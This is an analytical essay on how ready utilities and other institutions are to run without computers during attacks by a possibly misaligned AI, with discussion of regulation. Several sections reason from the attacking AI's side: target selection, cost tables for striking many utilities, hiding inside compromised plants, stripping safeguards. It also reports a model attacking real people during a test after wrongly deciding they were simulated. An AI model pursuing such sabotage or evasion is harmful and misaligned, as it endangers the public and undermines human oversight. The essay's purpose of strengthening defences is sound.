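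In March 2025, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee published figures showing that nine large banks and building societies had at least 803 hours of unplanned technology failures in about two years, an average of 89 hours each. Even well-funded institutions under close supervision evidently still fail. But the total is a poor measure of how much service remained, because it counts the hours when something was broken, and a customer whose banking app fails may still be able to pay by card or withdraw cash.

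### Why readiness declines

A utility can lose its fallback without deciding to when its operators retire. Tisdale reports that 57% of rural water operators plan to retire within ten years, and nearly a third within five. Many rural water systems have only one operator, who also drives the truck and answers the phone.

Suppose that each of the roughly 40,000 small American systems had one such operator, that a third of them left over the next five years, and that each town needed six months to find and train a replacement. About 2,700 systems would lose their operator every year, and at any given time about 1,300 would have nobody who knew the plant well. The assumptions are crude, but they show how a slow national trend could leave many towns unprepared at any moment.

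New equipment also removes the fallback. Wright told Congress that water utilities have been very successful at limiting attacks by working manually, partly because their machinery is outdated. Someone can still turn a valve by hand if it has a wheel. Wright wants utilities to make sure this ability is not "digitized away" as they modernise. A utility sees the savings from a new control system in its next budget, but the lack of a hand switch does no harm until someone needs it.

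Drills are easy to cut because they take up overtime and may interrupt the service. The American Water Works Association, an industry body, suggests a cheap version called a "Day without Automation", in which staff discuss how they would cope if their digital systems were unreliable or unavailable. This can expose a bad assumption, such as two plans counting on the same electrician, but it can't show whether the electrician remembers how to start the pump.

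People may also lose skills when AI takes over part of a task. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using an AI tool to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the tool, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

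The fall of six percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. The study was not randomised, and the clinics carried out many more examinations in the later period, so haste or tiredness may explain some of the difference. If the effect is real, though, it appeared within months and in doctors who had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations. A utility that drilled its staff once a year might not notice a similar decline until long after it happened.

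A study of pilots suggests that thinking skills fade before hand skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. By analogy, a water operator might remember how to open a valve but not which one to open or when to distrust a gauge.

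Newcomers may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, with AI help assigned at random. Those who had the help scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. One short session on a screen is very different from an apprenticeship at a pumping station, but random assignment rules out many of the other explanations that the Polish study leaves open. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that people who may have to take over automated infrastructure need simulator training and regular exercises. None of these three studies tested how much practice would be enough.

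### Easy to break into, hard to stop

An older plant can be easier to break into but better at carrying on by hand. If it has default passwords and a hand wheel on every valve, an attacker might get in within minutes but disrupt very little. A new plant with excellent passwords and no hand controls might keep out almost everybody, but stop completely if one attacker got in.

This weakens many confident claims about who is least prepared. Powelson (2026), in *NAWC Statement on Water System Cyber Attacks*, reports on behalf of private water companies that more than 90% of them have comprehensive cybersecurity plans, while many other utilities lack basic protections. The association favours uniform standards, and its members may well be harder to break into, but a count of plans doesn't show whether they could run for longer by hand. Bluefield Research attributes the gap to execution rather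 than scale in the title of *Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026), and the disclosed Minnesota victims ranged in size from about 1,700 people to about 80,000.

An AI choosing where to strike would need to get in and would need the damage to last, so it would matter a great deal whether institutions with weak security also had weak fallbacks. The United States has about 49,500 community water systems. If the tenth with the worst security were also the tenth with the worst fallbacks, about 4,950 systems would be weak in both. If the two weaknesses were unrelated, about 495 would be. If old machinery made the least secure plants the best at working by hand, there might be hardly any, at least until those plants replaced their machinery.

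## How many weak sites an AI could find and strike at once

The three views of where an AI would strike fit different cases, depending on what the AI can find out and how many places it can strike at once. An AI that could identify the least-ready institution but strike only once would probably strike that one. If it could strike only once and knew nothing about readiness, it might as well choose by size, which is easy to look up. If it could strike hundreds of places at once, it might bring down enough institutions to cause a wider failure without knowing in advance which were unready.

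### What a scan can show

On 19 August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* of AI-assisted attacks on a widely used family of industrial controllers. The agencies say the attackers use internet scanning services to find controllers that are exposed, out of date or otherwise poorly protected. The attackers also use AI to write the attack software, which the agencies believe has dramatically reduced the skill and time required. The agencies don't name the attackers or report any damage. They think the activity is mostly reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption.

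The closest the advisory comes to singling out small operators is a warning that owners who rely on outside contractors may not realise their controllers are exposed. In such cases an attacker could know more about a plant's weaknesses than its owner does.

The claim that small utilities suffer most comes from security companies. John Watters, chief executive of iCounter, told SC Media that this kind of attack is easy to repeat and does the most harm to the targets least able to respond. He described a water utility where one person looks after everything from email to the plant's controllers. The claim is plausible, but Watters gave no figures, and the EPA inspector general's scan left out the smallest systems.

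A scan reveals little about staff skills or the quality of drills. Older plants can be easier to break into, but their staff can also be better at running them by hand. An AI that judged fallback readiness by the age of a plant's software could easily target a town that is well prepared.

An intruder can learn more about a site than a scan would reveal. The agencies say the attackers use their access to study the sites they reach, so they may find out what a controller does and how the process around it works. They would still know little about the people who would have to take over.

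### What an AI inside an institution can learn

An AI that already works for an institution could know more about its fallback than the regulator does. A regulator typically sees a certificate and a written plan, and perhaps inspects the site every few years. An AI that schedules a utility's shifts and repairs could see that the standby pump has been off site since March, that the manager cancelled the last two drills, and that the only person who has ever run the plant by hand is on leave this week.

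Some of this information might exist nowhere else in a usable form. If staff ask the AI for advice on chemical doses, it can see how often they overrule it, which gives it some idea of how well they would manage without it. If the manager asks it to draft the emergency plan, it may have good reason to think nobody has practised the plan, even though the regulator has received a certificate for it.

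There seems to be no direct test of how well an AI can judge fallback readiness. The closest evidence is an experiment described in April 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran an AI agent in a sealed-off environment and tried to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that an AI can infer a lot from scraps of information, but research leaves more traces in a computer than the staff's ability to turn a valve by hand does.

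Records can also mislead an AI. Staff may report that a drill went well because nobody wanted to write anything else, and the AI would then overestimate the site's readiness, just as the regulator would. It could also underestimate readiness. Retired workers came back to help Norsk Hydro run production without computers, and no current staff roster would have listed them.

To pick the least-ready institution, the AI would have to compare many of them. A model working for one utility has information only about that utility. Copies of the same model may work for hundreds of others, but suppliers normally keep their customers' data separate, so the copies would need a way to share information. An AI at a contractor that maintains equipment for dozens of towns would have information about many more sites.

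The same knowledge could help the owner, who could ask the AI every morning what would happen if the AI stopped working. This would be an easy way to discover a missing pump or an unstaffed shift, but it would not help if that AI were planning the strike.

### Many sites in one week

Attackers can already reach many small sites at about the same time. Besides the Minnesota campaign, WaterWorld reports attacks on nine water systems in Michigan, again with no mention of AI.

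The number of sites reached is a poor guide to the number that stopped working. According to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*, officials counted a system as affected if investigators found malicious activity there, whether or not anyone lost water. They also had not established that every case had the same source. The FBI and EPA mentioned lost pressure and flooding in a warning at the end of July, according to The Hacker News, but did not connect those incidents to Minnesota.

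After the attack, Braham disconnected its water system from the internet and went on running it by hand. A city official told The Bond Buyer that this would continue for the foreseeable future and that the city didn't yet know what the extra labour would cost. An attack can therefore make a site harder to reach a second time while taking up more of its staff's time. If many towns were attacked at once, neighbouring towns would be looking for extra operators in the same week.

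The amount of work involved limits how many sites a human team can handle, but software could do much of that work. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that large groups of AI agents had coordinated an attack on a real company.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

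In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step hacking test. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts.

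AISI then built harder ranges with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has much stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had beaten it in every completed run. The run counts below come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

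| Model | Network | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Weak | 3 of 10 | — | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Weak | 6 of 10 | — | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardened | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hardened | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardened | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Less than eight months separated the first success on the weak network from the announcement about the hardened one. The gap between the models themselves was even shorter, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and AISI published results from other tests of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

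Few institutions can improve their fallback that quickly. A utility with an annual budget could have approved it before any model had beaten the weak network, and still been spending it when two models beat the hardened one.

Several test conditions made the task easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict what the models will do. The network had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was watching or responding. A setup error also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though without login details. The results are therefore much better evidence of what these models can do once inside a network than of whether they could break in.

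How much each condition matters depends on the target. AISI's test network had no security team, so it resembled a small town with one computer specialist and nobody on duty at night more than a bank or a large cloud company. Such a town may also have old and unusual equipment that the network didn't include, though. The tests are therefore better evidence of an AI's reach among weak institutions than of its chances against a well-defended shared supplier.

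Safeguards may also offer less protection over time. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted by Help Net Security, expects models that anyone can download to match the two Astra models at cyberattacks during 2027. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. An AI that had escaped its developer's control could remove them too, or use a copy that never had any.

Haigh thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He also notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he cautions that the results don't prove AI can beat every hardened organisation or avoid a capable security team.

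### How cheap attacks make up for poor information

If each attack takes few resources, an AI can attack every institution without first finding out which ones are unready. The institutions that can't work by hand will stop operating.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 utilities can't run without their computers, and that an attack on any utility has a 30% chance of getting in. Suppose also that judging by a rough clue, such as a utility's budget, would correctly flag 80 of the 100 unready utilities and wrongly flag 180 of the others. If each attempt costs $168, the expected results are as follows.

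| Utilities attacked | Break-ins | Utilities that stop | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 30 | 3 | $16,800 |
| The 260 that the clue picks out | 78 | 24 | $43,680 |
| The 100 unready ones, correctly identified | 30 | 30 | $16,800 |
| All 1,000 | 300 | 30 | $168,000 |

Perfect knowledge of every utility's fallback would save the AI about $151,000. That is a small sum for a government or a large company, and the whole campaign against 1,000 utilities would cost about as much as Arkansas City spent recovering from one attack. Keeping readiness secret therefore offers little protection against an adversary that can afford to strike widely.

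Cheap attacks also weaken the protection that a threshold provides. If an AI needs five failures and each attack has an independent 10% chance of causing one, 20 attacks have a 4% chance of causing at least five. The chance rises to 37% with 40 attacks and to 91% with 80, which would cost $13,440 in computing.

An AI can make up for a low success rate by attacking more institutions only if the threshold is a fixed number of failures. If society gets into serious trouble when a quarter of its institutions fail, an AI with a 10% success rate won't reach that threshold this way, because even attacking all of them would make only about a tenth fail. It would have to raise its success rate, and better fallback at ordinary institutions makes this harder.

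The $168 covers only the computing in a test, so it leaves out much of what a real campaign would need. A thousand attempts as long as the median run would use about 73 billion *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model processes. A misaligned AI would have to get that much computing power without anyone noticing the bill. The runs would also finish at different times, so to stop many plants together, the AI would have to stay hidden in the first ones while it worked on the rest. Each delay would give someone a chance to find it.

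Failed attempts may be the biggest drawback of attacking every utility. In the example, an AI that attacks all 1,000 utilities fails to get into 700 of them, and any of those failures could raise an alarm. An AI that knew exactly which utilities were unready would attack only those and fail just 70 times. An AI that has to avoid discovery therefore gains much more from accurate information than a saving in computing.

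### Pumps, defenders and motives

An attacker who takes over a company's office network still has much to do before it can stop the company's pumps. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates industrial controls. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April, but it got stuck on the office computers, so the failure was little evidence about its ability to attack a plant. The later version completed the range in three of ten attempts. A simulation still can't show whether a command would break a real pump, or how quickly someone standing next to it would notice.

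Better-protected targets remain difficult. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests in which models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. None of these results shows how a model would do against people trying to remove it from their systems.

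The tests also end when the model reaches its goal, so they don't show how long the damage would last. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, left some services offline a week later. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called the attack "AI-enabled". It isn't clear from the article how much of the work AI did, or whether the delay came from the damage or from caution during repairs.

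ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Better detection may explain some of the rise. A person usually decides to launch these attacks, so the count gives little indication of what an AI would do for its own reasons.

In AISI's network tests, researchers told the models to attack. An incident in July 2026 reveals more about motive, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets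 were simulated. Models from other companies gave similar results.

This is fairly good evidence that a capable model may harm outsiders without being told to. It is weak evidence for an AI that chooses where to strike, because such an AI would need its own aim and the patience to wait for the right moment, whereas Mythos 5 was working on a task people had given it. A model that does harm in this way would attack whatever seemed useful for the task, and might never take into account how long the victim could manage without its computers.

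## Can minimum standards raise the lowest level of readiness?

In the five-utility example, a rule that every utility must be able to run by hand for nine days would affect only the one that can currently manage just two, which would have to add seven more. An AI that could previously succeed with a three-day outage would then have to keep a plant's computers down for more than nine days.

How much more readiness utilities would need depends on how high the government sets the standard. A 14-day standard would affect two utilities, which would need 17 more days in total. A 90-day standard, close to the three months that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, would affect all five, which would need 375 more days in total.

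### Why liability isn't enough

A government could make institutions pay for the harm their failures cause to others, instead of inspecting them in advance. Varian compared two ways to do this. Under *strict liability*, a member of the group pays whenever the system fails, however careful it was. Under a *negligence rule*, it pays only if its effort fell below a required level. He found that strict liability generally fails to produce the best level of effort when the members of a weakest-link group differ, while a negligence rule can support it.

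In the earlier group of four, three members had a cost of 0.1 and one had a cost of 0.5. Without a rule, their chance of failure is at least 50%, while the best effort level for the group gives 20%. A strict rule could fine each member an amount equal to the other three's losses each time the system fails. Each member would then count everyone's losses but only its own costs, so the high-cost member would be willing to raise its effort until the chance of failure fell to 12.5%. But any common effort between zero and that level would still be an equilibrium, so the group might do too much or almost nothing.

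Suppose the standard is the effort needed for a 20% chance of failure, and the fine applies only to members that fall below it. Each member then does best by meeting the standard, whatever the others do, because the expected fine is larger than the saving from doing less. Going beyond the standard brings no benefit, so the group ends up at the best level.

Liability works only if the court knows the right level of readiness and the members can afford the fine. A town utility with 800 customers couldn't pay for a regional outage, which is a good reason to check its fallback beforehand. Liability also doesn't deter carelessness about a failure so severe that nobody would be left to sue.

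### Paying the member that loses

The high-cost member still does worse under the required level.

| Member's payoff | Best equilibrium | Required level | Required level, with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-cost member | 0.153 | −0.005 | 0.153 |
| Each of the other three | 0.431 | 0.639 | 0.586 |

Meeting the standard leaves the high-cost member slightly worse off than if it made no effort and the system never worked, an outcome worth zero. It therefore has good reason to lobby against the standard. The other three members gain 0.208 each. If each paid the high-cost member about 0.053, that member would be back where it started, and each of the three would still be 0.156 better off.

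Grants can make minimum standards easier to meet. New York adopted binding cybersecurity rules for water systems and offered grants to help them comply, according to Mondaq's *New York's New Water Systems And Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations*. A US Senate bill on hospital security, which two senators reintroduced in September 2026, would combine minimum standards with $1.3 billion in aid. National Law Review's *Congressional Action on Health Care Cybersecurity* reports that $800 million would go to rural and urban safety-net hospitals, which treat many patients who can't pay. The bill would also charge every covered organisation an annual fee, so better-off hospitals would help pay for oversight.

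Other grants miss the least-ready institutions. In 2026 the EPA announced $11.75 million for ten projects to protect drinking water from cyberattacks and extreme weather, under a programme that excludes systems with fewer than 10,000 customers. Even if that money were divided among the roughly 40,000 small systems, each would get less than $300.

### Scaling the requirement to an institution's reach

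In Varian's model, all members share one outcome, while Theorem 5.22 in Nagaraj and Lee covers institutions that can fail separately and pass the harm on to their neighbours.

Each institution chooses a level of prevention, c, between 0 and 1, at a cost of κc²/2. It loses w if harm reaches it. An unprotected institution faces a hazard λ₀ from direct attacks, and t is the strength with which harm passes along each connection. Up to the maximum of 1, the institution's own best choice and the best choice for everyone are:

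own choice: c = (wλ₀/κ) · M

best for everyone: c = (wλ₀/κ) · z

M measures the harm an unprotected institution does to itself, including harm that spreads to others and comes back. Adding the harm it passes on to everyone else gives z. The gap between the two choices is proportional to the institution's reach, z − M, and disappears only if the institution can't pass harm on or is already at the maximum.

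Suppose a maintenance contractor can log in to four utilities that are not connected to one another. If t is 0.5 and wλ₀/κ is 0.2, then M is 1 for all five, while z is 3 for the contractor and 1 for each utility.

| | Without a requirement | With a requirement scaled to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's prevention | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Each utility's prevention | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hazard at the contractor | 0.8λ₀ | 0.4λ₀ |
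| Hazard at each utility | 1.2λ₀ | 1.0λ₀ |

The extra prevention costs the contractor twice as much as it saves, so the contractor won't do it voluntarily. But the four utilities together gain as much as the extra prevention costs. As in the group of four, the utilities could cover the contractor's loss and still gain overall.

A uniform standard would work badly in this network. If it required 0.2 from everyone, it would change nothing. If it required 0.6, each utility would also spend twice as much as it saved, and nobody else would benefit because the utilities pass no harm on. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that supervisors should scale the requirement to an institution's position in the network rather than to its risk in isolation. They add that bringing all the institutions together wouldn't help, since each is already making its best choice whatever the others do.

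Prevention in this theorem refers to removing the means of catastrophic harm. Applying the theorem to fallback requires assuming that an institution that keeps working also stops harm from reaching its neighbours. That is reasonable for a chemical works that supplies a city's chlorine, but not when harm spreads through a stolen contractor password. The theorem also assumes that the hazard from direct attacks is fixed, so it doesn't account for an AI responding to a standard by attacking somewhere else.

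### What four existing rules require

Governments have many rules on security, but few of them set a level of fallback.

| Rule | Main fallback requirement | Who is exempt or treated more lightly | Who checks | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American grid security standards | Recovery plans, with tests at the most important sites | Low-impact sites face fewer rules, local distribution mostly none | Auditors, who can recommend fines | Binding |
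| EU NIS2 directive | Backup, recovery and crisis plans | Most organisations with fewer than 50 staff | National authorities | In force through national laws |
| EU financial resilience regulation (DORA) | Yearly tests, including switching to backups | Very small firms | Financial supervisors | Binding since January 2025 |
| CI Fortify, US version | Weeks to months of isolated operation | Nobody has to follow it | CISA, in a few pilot assessments | Guidance since May 2026 |

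Of the four, only CI Fortify gives a period for which an operator should be able to keep going.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid standards. Owners must classify their control centres, power plants and transmission sites as high, medium or low impact, according to Utility Dive. High-impact sites must run an operational test of their recovery plan every three years, but a tabletop discussion is enough for the more frequent tests in between. A separate NERC standard, on the loss of a control centre, comes closer to measuring fallback because it requires operators to work from their backup for at least two hours every year.

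In March 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC 2026) approved new controls for low-impact sites. NERC wanted to reduce the risk of a coordinated attack on many such sites at once, and an AI facing a threshold might attempt the same thing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025) says owners must verify who is connecting remotely, protect login details in transit and detect malicious communications. These measures may well keep intruders out, but none helps staff run a site after an intruder gets in.

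These requirements will also take years to apply. FERC's approval took effect on 26 May 2026, and NERC's plan gives owners about three years after that to comply. FERC allowed three years for an earlier low-impact standard too, because there were so many sites and the necessary equipment was in short supply.

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers 18 sectors, including drinking water. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover, so many small waterworks fall outside it. But it also applies to an organisation of any size that is a country's only provider of an essential service, which is a step towards basing the rule on how far the effects of a failure would spread. Governments had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline.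 In January 2026 the Commission proposed changes to simplify compliance.

DORA comes closest to what Nagaraj and Lee recommend. In November 2025 European supervisors named 19 technology suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical to the financial system, and the supervisors can now inspect them directly. Banks that use these suppliers must have plans for leaving them. Those plans would help with a gradual departure, but a bank might need months to carry one out, which is too slow if a supplier fails suddenly.

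CISA launched its version of CI Fortify on 5 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) notes that the initiative isn't binding but could still influence insurance disputes and lawsuits after an incident. If courts came to treat it as the normal standard of care, it would work a little like Varian's negligence rule.

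CISA has begun to assess how well some operators could work in isolation. POWER reports that the agency is giving priority to infrastructure that matters to the armed forces, which makes more sense against an adversary that picks the most consequential target than against one that looks for the least ready. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, pointed out that the level of service is difficult to set because a power company short of electricity can supply a hospital first, but water systems were not designed to favour one customer over another.

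### How the EPA's water rule ended

The United States came close to a rule that would have reached small water systems. States inspect these systems, usually every three years, in visits called sanitary surveys. On 3 March 2023 the EPA told states that existing regulations required them to examine the cybersecurity of a plant's control equipment during these surveys. The surveys cover systems of every size, including those too small to fall under the federal requirement to write an emergency plan.

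Missouri and other states sued, and a federal appeals court suspended the policy on 12 July. The EPA withdrew it in October, and the agency's head of water informed state regulators in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023). The industry body AWWA had argued that the EPA bypassed the process Congress set up, and that state inspectors lacked the expertise and resources for the job. It also feared that the public notices required after a survey would reveal a plant's weaknesses to attackers. That concern is serious when the adversary chooses its target, although an inspector could keep the details confidential. New York has since changed its freedom of information rules to protect confidential details of cybersecurity incidents.

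No compulsory federal rule has replaced the policy. Fox encouraged states to continue the reviews voluntarily. The older federal law still applies to systems with more than 3,300 customers, which must renew their certificates every five years. The EPA took at least 100 enforcement actions under this law between 2020 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. A manager who knowingly signs a false certificate can face criminal charges.

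New York's binding rules for drinking water systems use the same threshold of 3,300 customers. Systems above it must report incidents within 24 hours and start fixing known weaknesses within 120 days. Those with more than 50,000 customers must also monitor their networks and name someone responsible for security. The rules require a plan for responding to incidents, but most of the required work is finding and fixing weaknesses and reporting attacks.

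The Water Cyber Shield Act, which Senators Schiff and Klobuchar introduced in August 2026, would have the EPA check a representative sample of water systems against cybersecurity standards each year (Office of Senator Schiff, *Summary Water Cyber Shield Act*, 2026). If the EPA inspected 500 of the 49,500 community systems a year, each could expect a visit about once a century, which would put little pressure on any one system. But a random sample of 500 would let the EPA estimate the national failure rate to within about four percentage points, which no current inspection programme can do.

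AWWA (2026) prefers a bill that would let an independent industry organisation develop the minimum requirements under EPA oversight. Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, sees more resources as the solution, according to *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026). Legislators have resisted requirements for the smallest systems for most of two decades. Both sides seem to have a point in the group of four, where an unfunded requirement makes the high-cost member worse off, and funding may not go into fallback unless fallback is required.

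### Attacks on exempt institutions

According to Legis1, fewer than 10% of American community water systems serve 10,000 people or more, but those systems have 84% of the customers. A standard that covered only them would protect most customers but leave more than 90% of systems no better prepared. An AI looking for the easiest target could work out from the law which systems are exempt and attack one of them.

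Whether this is a good reason to include everyone depends on the AI's goal. Systems with fewer than 10,000 customers average about 1,200 each, so an AI would have to stop 1,000 of them to cut off as many people as stopping one large city's plant would. Forcing it to make 1,000 break-ins for the same result is worthwhile, even if some towns are no safer.

The exemption is harder to defend if a small system has an important customer. MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a warning from Philip Stupak, a former assistant national cyber director at the White House, that small rural water districts may supply data centres while lacking the staff to resist an attack. A threshold of 3,300 residents would miss such a district because a data centre uses a lot of water but has hardly any residents. A rule based on who depends on the service would include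 the district if someone has kept a record of those customers.

### Paper plans and real drills

Compliance takes staff time that an institution could spend on practice. FERC estimates that the 12 grid security standards create 833,369 hours of paperwork a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Cyber Shields for Power Grid Get Routine Three-Year Extension*. Across 1,492 companies and other bodies, that averages about 559 hours each, more than a quarter of a full-time job. Large companies probably do most of this work, but a utility's only computer specialist would have little time left for drills if the utility had to do anything close to the average.

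The remedy is to test the ability itself. "The reality is, if you haven't tested it, you don't really know", said Matthew Rogers, a control systems expert at CISA, in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. To check a nine-day standard, an inspector could ask staff to disconnect the controllers for two hours and watch what happens, then work out whether the utility has the people and supplies to continue for the full nine days. With one operator per 12-hour shift, nine days takes 18 shifts. If nobody works more than six, the utility needs three trained operators, but many rural systems have only one.

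Even a genuine test can miss a weakness. American hospitals have to run their emergency generators regularly, yet NYU Langone hospital in New York had to evacuate about 300 patients when its backup power failed during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Floodwater had reached the fuel pumps in the basement, a vulnerability that a routine generator test on a dry day wouldn't have revealed. A test of fallback against an AI could similarly miss an out-of-date paper manual, or radios that rely on the same network as the controllers.

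Real tests also need inspectors. In September 2026, CISA ended six free assessments for infrastructure operators because of concerns about its workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *CISA cuts critical infrastructure security services, concerns grow over the shrinking agency* that operators now get a questionnaire to fill in themselves. If regulators also rely on self-assessment, nobody might check whether operators meet a tough standard.

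### The cost at minor sites

Requiring every small waterworks to be able to run manually for weeks could cost a lot of money where little is at stake. Lillethun and Sharma (2024) find in *Strategic Cyberwarfare* that such a rule might also provoke the attacker. In their model, an attacker and a defender choose their spending at the same time, and whoever spends more on an entrance to the network wins that entrance. The defender has to guard every entrance, so the strength of its incentive is the value of the network divided by the number of entrances.

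Suppose a network is worth 300 to the defender and 20 to the attacker, and spending costs both sides the same. With 10 entrances, the defender's value per entrance is 30, which is more than the attacker's 20. Private owners then spend too little, and a requirement helps. With 20 entrances, the defender's value per entrance falls to 15. A coordinated defence is then likely to draw heavier spending from the attacker, so the defender pays more without becoming much safer. Lillethun and Sharma therefore favour central rules only for systems where a breach would cause very high losses and there are few entrances.

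The model is about keeping intruders out, and fallback may work differently. A town that can run its pumps by hand doesn't have to outspend anyone on keeping intruders out, because an attacker gains less by getting in. Fallback is therefore less likely to provoke a response, though it still costs money.

Minor sites also matter more if the AI needs many failures at once. In the earlier example, 80 attacks had a 91% chance of causing at least five failures. If a standard halved the success rate at every site, from 10% to 5%, that chance would fall to 37%. The AI could restore the 91% chance by attacking 160 sites, which would cost another $13,440 in computing. The standard would still help, mainly because defenders would have twice as many chances to notice an attack.

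A tiered rule can avoid much of the waste. Small systems might have to be able to run by hand for a few days and keep a tested list of people to call, while large systems and those with critical customers would have to be able to run by hand for weeks. The right number of days for each tier depends on how long an AI could keep the computers down, and there is little evidence on that.

### Did any standard raise readiness?

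Very little evidence connects a cybersecurity standard to how long an institution can work without its computers. Calderone noted that no public data show how many operators used CISA's assessments or what effect they had. The number of water control screens on the public internet fell sharply after 2024, but this improved security rather than fallback readiness, and much of the drop came from voluntary help.

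The Minnesota attacks don't show whether the federal requirement to have an emergency plan made a difference. The law required a plan from Plymouth, which kept running, but not from Braham, whose plant stopped. Maple Plain is also small enough to be exempt, yet it kept running, and the damage differed from town to town.

Texas provides better evidence, though it concerns power plants and cold weather. After a freeze caused blackouts in 2011, FERC and NERC recommended, but did not require, that plants protect their equipment. In February 2021 another freeze stopped so many plants that more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. Texas then made weatherproofing compulsory and sent inspectors to check it. During a hard freeze in January 2024, demand reached a winter record, but the state's grid operator ordered no blackouts.

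The requirement probably explains some of the improvement, but the 2021 storm was colder and lasted longer, and Texas had since added a lot of solar power and batteries. When FERC later approved a national cold-weather standard, it also ordered more data collection, which may help separate these causes. Weatherproofing is also easier to inspect than skill. A heater that worked in 2022 will probably still be there in 2027, but the operator who knew the manual valves may have retired.

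## Will institutions coordinate without being compelled?

A town could train its water staff in manual operation without being required to, but whether it does depends partly on what it expects other owners to do. If harm spreads from one system to another, other owners' neglect can make the town's training less worthwhile. If an attacker hits only the least-ready target, the town mainly wants to be better prepared than at least one other owner.

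### When a neighbour's neglect discourages effort

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models the problem behind the Lockerbie bombing, which is that an airline that screens its own bags may still carry a bomb transferred from another airline. Because a plane can be lost only once, screening is worth less to an airline that could still lose the plane to a transferred bomb.

In their example with two airlines, a disaster costs 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. Screening costs 185. It saves an expected 200 if the other airline also screens, but only 180 if it doesn't. So either both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does and each can expect to lose 280.

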